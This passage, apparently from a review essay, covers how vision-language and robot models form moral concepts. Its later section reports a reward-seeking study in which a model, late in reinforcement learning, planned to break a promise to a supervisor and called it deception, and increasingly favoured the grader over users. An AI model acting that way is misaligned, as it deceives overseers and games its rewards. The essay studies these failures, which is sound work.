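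The caption condition has its own weakness, because its instructions asked the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict. The model had therefore put the issue into words before it gave a verdict, a step the image condition did not include. The lack of that step may explain some of the gap, although the models did not need it when they read the plain text.

Responding to numbers is also a doubtful standard for human judgment. Many people would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, however many lives it saved, and Yang and colleagues cite a study across 45 countries that confirmed a widespread aversion to harming someone by direct force. A person who would never sacrifice anybody would also produce a flat line, at zero. But Llama's flat line was at about 0.3, which means it often chose to act even when that would kill ten people to save one. That choice is consistent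 with neither saving the most lives nor refusing to kill, and Llama made it about three times as often with pictures as with text.

No human volunteers in the experiment judged the same dilemmas in both forms. People may also change their minds when they see a victim, so perfect consistency could be a stricter standard than people meet.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Gemini's steadiness and the larger Qwen model's advantage suggest that the gap could be smaller in newer models, but these results can't show that it has closed.

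### Whether the verdict depends on the picture

A model could pass a consistency test by ignoring the pictures. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by pairing each of 8,444 generated pictures with several written actions, 21,977 in all. People in the United States and Britain rated how morally acceptable each action would be in the setting shown, from 1 to 5. They also said whether their judgement came from the text, the picture or both, and the picture played a part in 82 per cent of cases.

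In one example, the written action is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. That sounds risky, but people rated it as neutral because the picture shows someone suffering from the heat, a worried older person and a public place in daylight. Another action for the same picture is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, which people judged harmful from the words alone.

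The six models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are newer than most of those in the dilemma study. All six scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of overall ranking, but that score did not reveal most of their weakness in ranking actions that shared a picture. The researchers took pairs of such actions whose average human ratings were at least one point apart and checked whether each model put them in the same order as people did. The models were right 53 to 62 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. When the researchers compared one human rater with the other two, that rater was right 72 per cent of the time.

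Park and colleagues also asked the models to explain their ratings, and had GPT-4o classify whether each explanation depended on the picture or only mentioned it. Where people had relied at least partly on the picture, 54 to 79 per cent of the models' explanations depended on the text alone or on nothing specific. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share, even though it almost never invented visual details. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's classifications only 71.5 per cent of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

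Removing the picture gives more direct evidence. When an explanation seemed to depend on the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a grey patch and asked again. The rating moved by a point or more in only 31 to 44 per cent of cases, compared with 49 to 66 per cent when an explanation depended on the text and they replaced the text. A rating can stay the same because the text supports it too, but the difference suggests that the models often cited a picture that had little effect on their ratings.

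The human reports also have limits, because people may not always know what influenced their ratings. Many of the actions came from an older text-only collection with its own moral labels, and people's ratings differed from those labels about as often when they credited the text as when they credited the picture.

Pictures changed the models' verdicts a great deal in Yang and colleagues' study but too little in Park and colleagues', perhaps because the studies put the words in different places. Park and colleagues described the action in the written prompt, and the models relied on that text. Yang and colleagues put all the important words inside the picture, and several models lost track of them. In both studies, the models judged best when they received the morally important facts as ordinary text.

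### How often a verdict changes anyway

A model that gives different verdicts on a text and a picture might also give different verdicts on two versions of the same picture. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models for this using Moralise, a 2025 collection of real photographs paired with text, which experts had labelled as showing right or wrong conduct across 13 moral topics. The models changed their verdicts 40 per cent of the time on average when the researchers altered the material without changing its moral content.

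Most of those changes in judgement followed edits to the text of the exchange, which reversed about 42 to 63 per cent of judgements, depending on the type of edit. The two types of edit to the pictures reversed only about 12 and 25 per cent. These results therefore don't show that moral judgement is weaker in vision than in language. The models' reliance on words may be one reason why edits to the text had more effect.

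Commercial models seem to change their verdicts less often than open ones when a user disagrees. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested 13 models on the Moralise photographs without captions. After each model gave its verdict, a user disagreed but offered no new evidence. Open models changed 34 per cent of their verdicts on average, and commercial models changed 7 per cent. On a second set, of generated pictures, the averages were 43 and 16 per cent. GPT-4o changed only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on the photographs, while one open model, InternVL3.5 38B, changed 66 per cent.

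This instability makes any single comparison between text and pictures hard to interpret, so an experiment also needs to measure how often rewording the text changes a model's verdict. Suppose a model gives different verdicts on the written and pictured forms of 30 dilemmas out of 100. If rewording the text also changes its verdict on 25, most of the difference has little to do with vision. If rewording changes its verdict on only 2, vision probably matters.

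### Training moral categories into pictures

Developers could also try to teach a model the same moral categories for pictures and text directly. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) did this with CLIP, which places pictures and captions in a single space. Its categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A picture can show virtue or vice in each category, or neither.

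MoralCLIP adds a second aim to CLIP's usual training, which is that the similarity between a picture and any other picture's caption should match the overlap in their moral labels. The target is

2 × (labels in common ÷ labels that either one has) − 1

Suppose a photograph of a nurse comforting a colleague has the labels "care" and "loyalty", and a caption about feeding a stray dog has only "care". They share one of the two labels, so the target is 0. It would be 1 if their labels were identical and −1 if they shared none.

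The researchers tested the result by using one item to search for others. A score of 100 means every item sharing a moral label with the query ranked above every item that didn't. The middle column shows CLIP after further training on the same moral pictures and captions without the labels.

| Search | Original CLIP | Same pictures, no labels | MoralCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to picture | 42.1 | 42.4 | 71.7 |
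| Text to text | 38.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 |
| Picture to text | 39.8 | 41.3 | 64.4 |
| Text to picture | 39.9 | 41.1 | 66.8 |

The labels account for nearly all the improvement. Showing the model thousands of morally charged pictures barely changed how it arranged them, which counts against the idea that moral categories will emerge from pictures. A version that swapped pictures and captions within the same moral category did somewhat better, reaching 54 on picture-to-picture search, but choosing what to swap required the labels.

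Many of those labels are doubtful. Only 2,401 of the 15,000 training pictures came from a set that people had rated, and a classifier trained on such ratings labelled the rest. The researchers also had people label 200 pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. People also agreed poorly with one another, especially about fairness. The search test used pictures with human ratings, so the gains are real, but what the model learned about authority may largely reflect how the classifier labels pictures rather than how people do.

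MoralCLIP also comes closer to human judgment only in which pictures it treats as similar. Given a photograph of a handshake, it finds pictures of companionship and shared work, whereas the original CLIP finds other black-and-white photographs. Grouping pictures this way would not help anyone decide whether the people shaking hands had made a fair deal.

### Recognising danger to people

People argue less about physical danger than about any other kind of harm, and robots must recognise it to avoid it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests that includes questions based on hospital injury records. Given written rules of conduct for robots, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 88 to 95 per cent of the injury questions, compared with 49 per cent for random answers.

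Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added video. The models first read scenarios, such as one about a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and picked the most likely injury from a list. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92 per cent. They were less accurate at recognising risks in short generated videos, by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 per cent for GPT-5 and a smaller margin for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

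However, the 287 videos did not show the 319 written scenarios. In about two-thirds of the videos nobody was at realistic risk, although some looked as if someone might be. The scenarios and videos also came from Google's models, which could have favoured Gemini. Above all, the text mentions the pill in the child's mouth, while a model watching a video has to notice it and could miss it without having a different concept of poisoning.

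Robot developers have started to include pictures in safety training. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google trained its robot reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, on safety questions in both text and pictures. After this training, the model judged physical safety about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that a newer version, released in July 2026, stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near, resumes work once the area is clear, and beats its predecessor and other leading models on tests of detecting people nearby. This is progress on recognizing the human shape, the most visible part of the concept of a person.

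Other tests examine how models act when there is danger. With the July release, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. In *LEASH* (2026), from November, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon controlled a physical robot. Tasks included moving a cleaver around a hand and giving a person a small knife. None of the four models completed either task safely, and in many attempts they never began the movement.

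In simulation, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people. The models seem to have been more cautious when the person was real, which is reasonable near a cleaver and doesn't indicate that they misunderstood the danger. This difference suggests another reason to doubt the cartoon dilemmas, since a model that takes less care with simulated people may sacrifice a figure in a video game more readily than a person in a photograph.

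### Two concepts of harm, or one applied unevenly

When a model judges the same facts differently depending on whether they are shown or described, there are two main explanations. It may have learned one concept of harm from text and another from pictures, so that it fails to recognise some harms when it sees them (a boundary gap). Or it may have a single concept that its developers trained it to act on mainly through written examples, so that it recognises the harms it sees but gives them too little weight in its decision (an action gap).

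Yang and colleagues lean partly towards the second explanation, since most safety training uses text. They also suggest that a striking visual detail may prompt a quick reaction instead of reasoning. As evidence about safety training, they report that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer 0.55 per cent of the trolley problems in text and 0.06 per cent as pictures. Its refusal rate for purely factual questions about the same scenes showed no such difference. But the trolley-problem rates amount to roughly 56 and 6 refusals among more than 10,000 dilemmas, with the adjustable safety filters turned down. Gemini's verdicts also changed less than any other model's.

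Other results from the same study suggest that missing safety training is not the whole explanation. LLaVA had received little safety training of any kind, yet its judgments changed most. GPT-4o mini belongs to a family that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together, and its judgments also depended less on the number of lives when the scene was shown in a picture.

In the caption condition, the models judged their own notes on a picture much as they judged the original text, which shows that they could extract most of the relevant facts from the picture. Both explanations allow for this, since a model with two concepts would apply the one it learned from text once the picture had been turned into words. Yang and colleagues also examined the internal states of the Qwen3-VL models and found that they roughly fell into groups by the moral concern the answer favoured, with pictures as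 well as with text. This could mean that the models use a single set of moral concepts, but different concerns came with different dilemmas, so the groups might only reflect the subject of each scene.

The best hint that models already have the knowledge comes from a robotics model. Jindal and colleagues further trained a version of Gemini Robotics-ER on 200 pictures, each paired with a rule about what a robot could safely handle. It then broke such rules less often than any of the leading models they tested. Two hundred examples are too few to teach a model what is hot, heavy or fragile, so the training probably taught it to use knowledge it already had. Qin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image training and categories such as "mammal". But many of the rules concerned the robot's own limits, such as the weight it could lift, and a model might need to learn much more to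 recognise an injustice.

Experimenters could separate the explanations by asking the model what is happening in each picture, whether it leaves anyone worse off, and what to do about it. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest that the model had misread the picture. If it described the scene correctly but missed the harm, its visual concept of harm would be at fault. If it recognised the harm and still recommended the harmful action, the fault would lie in its value training. Experimenters could also use only written cases to train a model to prevent poisonings, then test it on videos of children and pill bottles.

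If models have one concept of harm across modalities, developers may be able to fix the problem by adding pictures, sound and robot recordings to their existing value training. If models have a separate concept for each modality, good answers to written questions are weak evidence of how a robot will behave, and developers could have to check another concept of harm with every new sensor.

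## Whether human-like concepts make human values easier to learn

Suppose a father pours equal amounts of juice into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one, and his young daughter complains that the tall glass holds more. Both want fair shares, but they disagree about what is fair because she doesn't yet have an adult's concept of volume. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of mistake to argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values.

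Rane and colleagues also call language vital but not sufficient. They see promise in grounding because they expect models whose concepts match ours across the senses to use words more as people do. Part of their evidence is PaLM-E, a 2023 model that combined a language model with a robot's sensor data and did well at both robot tasks and questions about pictures. But good performance doesn't show that a model's concepts are human-like, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether training on human feedback makes them so.

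### Watching Alice look for coffee

An AI system can learn what people value by watching what they do and working out which goals would explain it. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The goals take the form of a reward function, R, which gives a number to each thing a person might do in each situation. After seeing a route ζ, the observer rates each possible reward function by

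P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

Here P(R) is how likely R seemed beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is how likely someone with those goals would be to take that route. The second depends on what the person thinks her options are, and the usual methods assume she knows them all.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this assumption can go wrong. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through some unlocked buildings. She doesn't realise they are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows the buildings are unlocked, and assumes that she knows too, concludes that she prefers fast food.

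The remedy is to infer Alice's picture of the city along with her goals. The observer considers pairs made up of a reward function and a map T̃ that she might have in mind, which can differ from the true map T:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the unlocked buildings. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. Her trip to the fast-food place rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the buildings. She prefers fast food in two of the remaining three, so the observer gives that a probability of 2/3. An observer who assumes she knows about the buildings is certain of it. The next day Alice is in a district where an ordinary street leads to another branch of the bakery, and she goes there. The two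 trips are consistent only if she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the buildings. The observer who assumes she knew has to treat one of the trips as a mistake.

In the simulations, a traveller who overlooked the shortcuts reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The observer that ignored the possibility of overlooked shortcuts was confident that the traveller preferred the other goal, while the observer that allowed for it correctly identified the preferred goal.

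There is also a limit on how much worse the simpler observer can do at the real task:

performance gap ≤ γ × |R|max ÷ (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

The last factor is the largest difference between the true map and Alice's, |R|max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight she gives to the future. For each unit of difference between the maps, the gap can reach 90 times the largest reward when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when γ is 0.99. The formula gives the worst effect a misunderstanding could have when someone plans far ahead, not the usual effect.

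Rane and colleagues then gave 100 people the same task. Participants watched replays of routes through the mazes, then answered whether each traveller had realised that the shortcuts were passable and which goal the traveller preferred. In three of the four scenarios, at least 98 per cent got the preference right. In the hard one, where the traveller had overlooked the shortcuts and could seldom reach the preferred goal, 70 per cent did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that allowed for ignorance and at 0.76 with those of the observer that didn't, although four scenarios are very few for a correlation. The instructions had warned participants that travellers might not be paying attention to the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's ignorance when reminded, but not how often they do so unprompted.

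The example supports teaching machines human concepts alongside their own, which is slightly different from replacing their concepts with human ones. The successful observer kept its own map, so it knew that the buildings were unlocked, and it also knew that Alice might not know this. With her map alone, it would have inferred her taste correctly but couldn't have told her about the way in. The pointers problem raises the same difficulty about an AI system that adopts a person's mistakes.

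Better sensors could even cause the error. An observer who also thought the buildings were locked would learn nothing about Alice's taste from the first trip and would infer it correctly from the second. A camera that showed people walking through the buildings would then give the observer a more accurate map but lead it to a worse conclusion about Alice. A camera that recorded where she looked would be more useful. Similarly, a medical robot with an excellent view of an operation still shouldn't infer that the surgeon meant to leave a clamp inside the patient.

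### Why errors grow as similarity judgements diverge

People can also teach a system by scoring its choices. If a robot gets a low score for stealing a sweet, its owner would like it to avoid stealing a wallet without first trying it. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse this with a Gaussian process, a method that predicts the score of a new case from the scores of similar ones. The prediction is

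ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

The list y contains the known scores, K is a table of the similarities among the known cases, and K* contains their similarities to the new case. The method measures similarity as covariance, which is how closely two scores are expected to vary together. K⁻¹ keeps near-duplicate cases from counting as separate evidence.

With two known cases that are equally similar to the new one, the formula reduces to

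ŷ = c* × (y₁ + y₂) ÷ (σ² + c)

Here c* is the covariance of each known case with the new one, c is the covariance between the two known cases, and σ² is the variance of each. Suppose a person has scored both stealing a coin from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −1, with σ² = 1 and c = 0.2. The new case is leaving a restaurant without paying.

A learner with a covariance of 0.6 between the new case and each old one predicts 0.6 × (−2) ÷ 1.2 = −1.0. A learner with a covariance of 0.3 predicts 0.3 × (−2) ÷ 1.2 = −0.5. Both had the same lessons, but the second learner scores leaving without paying as only half as bad. If its only alternative had a predicted score of −0.7, it would leave without paying.

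A mismatch in the covariance between the two old cases affects the prediction less. If a learner's covariance between the theft and the unpaid taxi were 0.5 instead of 0.2, and everything else stayed the same, it would predict 0.6 × (−2) ÷ 1.5 = −0.8. The covariance is again off by 0.3, but the prediction is off by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Wynn and colleagues connect these errors to the correlation ρ between the person's similarities and the learner's. If both sets have the same average and the same spread σ, their typical difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This difference rises steeply as the correlation first drops below 1, from zero at a perfect match to about 0.45σ at a correlation of 0.9. It then grows more slowly, reaching σ at 0.5 and about 1.41σ at 0.

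The calculation measures error against the predictions of a learner that shares the person's similarity judgments, so it doesn't show that those judgments lead to the right answer. Two operations can look alike to almost anyone but differ morally because one surgeon lied about the insurance. A learner that copied people's sense of which operations are alike might wrongly apply one operation's score to the other.

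### Fifty actions and a thousand choices

Wynn and colleagues first tested the prediction in more than 2,300 simulated runs. They built a perfect similarity table from invented moral scores, then scrambled part of it. Learners with more accurate tables settled on the best actions sooner and tried fewer different actions. Learners with bad enough tables did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately. But the perfect table already contained the answer, because it was built from the scores that the learners were trying to discover.

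The experiment with human data avoids this problem. It used 50 written actions, such as paying for a cup of coffee, refusing to pay a taxi driver, and divorcing a wife because she doesn't clean the house from top to bottom every day. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality. The experiment also used similarity tables from 20 language models. GPT-4's table was the closest to the human one, with a correlation of only 0.40.

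A simple learner then used one model's table to make 1,000 choices. Each time it picked from ten actions, received a score close to the human average, and updated its predictions. Only 25 of the 50 actions were available during these choices. The learner then chose among the other 25 without further feedback, which tested whether its learning generalized to new actions. The experiment was repeated 100 times for each language model, and any choice with a human score below 50 counted as bad.

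The table shows how each result correlated with the language model's agreement with people about similarity. If human-like similarities help, this agreement should correlate positively with average score and negatively with bad choices.

| Quality | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
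| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities helped most with new actions, and for nine of the ten qualities they both raised the average score and reduced bad choices. As the theory predicts, similarities between old and new actions mattered more than similarities among the old ones. For morality, the former had a correlation of 0.77 with the average score on new actions, and the latter had a correlation of 0.50.

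The results for safety during learning are more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the learners with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these bad choices were mostly actions with scores just under 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer actions with scores near 0. That is probably a good tradeoff, but it means that the count of bad choices depends heavily on where the researchers set the cutoff.

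Difficulty is the exception on new actions. The researchers suspect that people differ too much in what they find hard for an average to be informative. They may be right, but the human similarity table itself worked far better for difficulty than an arbitrary table based on the length of each description.

The length table also served as a check on the other qualities. On morality, a learner using the length table made 594 bad choices out of 1,000 while learning, compared with 38 for a learner using the human table. When the score was the length of the description, the length table did better than the human table during learning. Human-like similarities therefore help with human values in particular, not with every task.

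The correlations in the table probably look more certain than they are, because each of the 100 runs seems to be counted separately, although there were only 20 language models. The best evidence that similarity causes the improvement comes from another test, in which the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and every model's performance improved. But the blending added human judgement, not images or sound.

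The practical benefit was harder to see in a final test, in which nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, played the same game directly in text. Even the worst averaged about three immoral choices in 1,000, and most averaged fewer than one. The models' agreement with people about similarity still correlated with their scores, but only weakly (0.10). Their developers had already trained them on human preferences, and the task was too easy to distinguish between them.

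The experiment also reduces each quality to one number, averaged over 20 people, which can hide the kind of disagreement Sommers found about consent. This kind of simplification is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

### Where the human judgements come in

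Wynn and colleagues kept each similarity table fixed, but real training changes a model's representations. They also used only written descriptions, and none of the 20 language models had a counterpart that differed only in whether it was trained on images. The experiment shows that human-like similarities help a learner, but not that training on images, sound or action would produce them.

Later work partly addresses the fixed tables. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained text-only language models on one value at a time, such as a kind of honesty. They then measured how the models' behaviour changed on 66 values, using thousands of scenarios where two values called for different actions. They cite a surprising side effect from another 2026 study, in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to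 promote conspiracy theories.

They then tried to predict the side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. This fits the idea that a model extends what it learns to things it represents as similar, even when its representations can change. The models also agreed closely with one another about which values were similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare those similarities with people's.

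Robotics offers a closer test of learning from pictures. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that robot designers shouldn't expect a robot's representations to match a person's on their own, and that a mismatch can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward function. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that picks up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, when its owner wants the bag held by the edges to keep the crisps whole.

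In one simulated task, a robot had to push objects to a goal, and the simulated user wanted it to push them together rather than one at a time. Tian and colleagues gave the robot videos of the task done well and rewarded it for matching them, using several visual networks to measure the match. The figures below are correlations between each method's reward and the user's true reward.

| Training | Pushing objects together | The same with clutter on the table |
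|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| First-person video with language | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| First-person video with parts hidden | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus pictures of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 150 preference rankings, used to predict the reward directly | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 150 preference rankings, used to reshape the representation | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Training on pictures and video produced rewards that barely tracked what the user wanted. A network can recognise blocks and a goal area and still treat two videos as similar because the blocks end up in the right place both times. Nothing in that training leads it to give special weight to whether the blocks moved together. The preference rankings supplied that information, and they helped most when used to change which videos the network treated as similar. Robots trained with the reshaped representation succeeded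 about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent or less for those trained with the other methods.

The last two methods both started from a network trained on photographs, which may have helped, but no version was tested without that training, so the size of its contribution is unknown. Tian and colleagues also used their method on a real robot for three tasks, including the crisps, and needed only a fifth as many human preference rankings. That saves considerable time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, although the value being learned was only a preference about where to hold a bag.

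An earlier project separated concepts from preferences more cleanly. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. The answers were meant to reveal which features of a movement matter to people, such as how close the arm passes to a laptop, without asking them what they want. Someone may want a full mug kept away from the laptop and an empty one kept near it to save space, and the robot can use the same concept of distance for both.

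In simulations, a representation trained on these judgements made later preferences easier to learn than one trained without human input. In a study with ten people, it predicted the relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network, and it also worked for people who hadn't supplied similarity judgements. But the gain in learning preferences was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues blame this partly on the difficulty of judging three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. They had also told participants which two features to consider. Their study shows that people can teach a robot some of their concepts by comparing movements, but it doesn't show that a robot would pick up those concepts by moving.

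The missing experiment would compare a text-only model with its image-trained counterpart, give both the same small set of human moral judgements, and count how many each needs to predict the rest. Park and colleagues' collection could supply the judgements, because people marked whether each one depended on the text, the picture or both. Both models could read descriptions of the pictures, and the judgements that depended only on text would serve as a control. Showing the image-trained model the pictures would add a problem, because in Yang and colleagues' dilemmas some moral distinctions that models made in text weakened when the models were shown the scene.

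### A promise to a supervisor

A model that learns the right concept of a promise from very few examples can still break promises. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The difference won't show in its behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

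Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leaders by changing what the models believed about both. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, the two copies' behaviour should differ in a predictable direction. The documents gave both preferences because a model told only about the grader's might reasonably assume that users want the same thing. They never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

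The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified which of the three a model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users ahead of the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The preferences concerned trivial coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As the run progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The balance among those other three changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anything it read.

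The researchers also tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

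The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A poor concept of promising probably doesn't explain this, because the two late copies came from the same model and the documents differed mainly in who wanted honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model planned to make the promise and break it, and called this explicit deception, so it evidently recognised what it was doing. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports for a regulator, the late model also responded more than the early one to beliefs about the grader.

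This is a very clear example of an action gap. If a developer had asked the late model whether using the tool would break its promise, it would probably have answered correctly. More human-like similarity judgements wouldn't obviously have helped, since the model wasn't confusing a broken promise with a kept one.

The evidence is limited to one training run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and mostly to short coding tasks. The fictional documents may have had effects besides instilling the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues caution that the method works only if the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. They expect a reasonable match because "grader", "user" and "developer" are natural abstractions that any capable model would benefit from forming during training.

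That argument draws a worrying conclusion from Wentworth's hypothesis. If useful concepts tend to form in any good predictor, a model will form a concept of what its grader rewards as readily as a concept of honesty, and during training the concept of the grader will guide it to a high score more reliably. Højmark and colleagues describe findings that Anthropic published in June 2026 about Claude Fable 5, a newer model. Its internal states differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat and those that weren't. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

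Grounding could sharpen a model's concept of what people want or its concept of what the grader rewards. A household robot that learns from cameras may get a better idea of what a clean kitchen is, and also of which corner the grader's camera can't see. Researchers could find out which effect matters more by running Højmark and colleagues' test on a text-only model and a matched model trained with images, after giving both the same reinforcement learning. If grounding helps a model act on human values, the model trained with images should less often do what the grader rewards when that differs from what people want.

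## Whether agreement lasts under optimisation and in new situations

Reinforcement learning is a form of optimisation, which means searching for whatever scores highest. Planning is too, when a system compares many plans and carries out the one that best fits a concept it has learned. This search makes small mismatches between a model's concept and a human one matter far more than in ordinary use.

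### What a search does with a 1 per cent error

Suppose a hospital's planning system scores plans by how freely the patient would agree to treatment. People would rate the same plans from 0 to 10, with every rating equally common. On 99 per cent of plans, the system's score matches people's rating exactly. On the other 1 per cent, it is a random number between 0 and 20. One plan in that 1 per cent is to sedate nervous patients before asking for their consent, because sedated patients say yes at once.

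The system draws some plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. On average, this happens:

| Plans compared | Chance that the system misjudged the winner | System's score for the winner | People's rating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 40% | 12.1 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 18.0 | 5.0 |

With ten plans to choose from, picking the one the system scores highest works better than picking at random. With 1,000, about five plans score above 10, which can happen only when the system misjudges a plan, so it picks one of those five. People would rate that plan 5 on average, the same as one picked at random. The system's own score keeps rising as it searches more plans, so anyone who watched only that score would think the longer search was working.

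The harm comes from the large overestimates. If the misjudged plans also scored between 0 and 10, only 1 winner in 100 would be a mistake, however long the search. Developers couldn't easily tell these two cases apart, because a test on 50 ordinary plans would more likely than not contain no mistakes. High average agreement therefore does little to answer the worry about ontologies, since an agent built to collect diamonds can judge every engagement ring correctly and still collect large numbers of fakes.

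Hundreds of models predict the responses of visual neurons about equally well, according to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). The researchers used leading models to search for images that would drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. The monkeys' responses to these images revealed differences between the models that had not been apparent from their predictions.

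### Natural or merely convergent

How far a model's concepts can drift from human ones may depend on why the two agreed. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis attributes the agreement to the structure of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes a weaker explanation borrowed from biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look nothing like sharks or dolphins. The essay argues that minds likewise arrive at the same concept when they learn from similar surroundings under similar pressures, and that a change in their design or training can break the agreement.

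Sensors are among the conditions that learners may share. The essay's author expects an agent that relies on sonar or smell to form some concepts that differ from those of an agent that relies on sight. If so, grounding would help in a specific way, because a camera would make a model's circumstances more like a person's. One commenter replied that agents with different senses should still converge on many of the same concepts, since they all need to predict well and save time and memory. The commenter also found it unclear how a concept that belongs to the world differs from one that many similar learners reach. The difference is easiest to see when conditions change, because a concept that depends only on the world should survive a new architecture or a stronger search.

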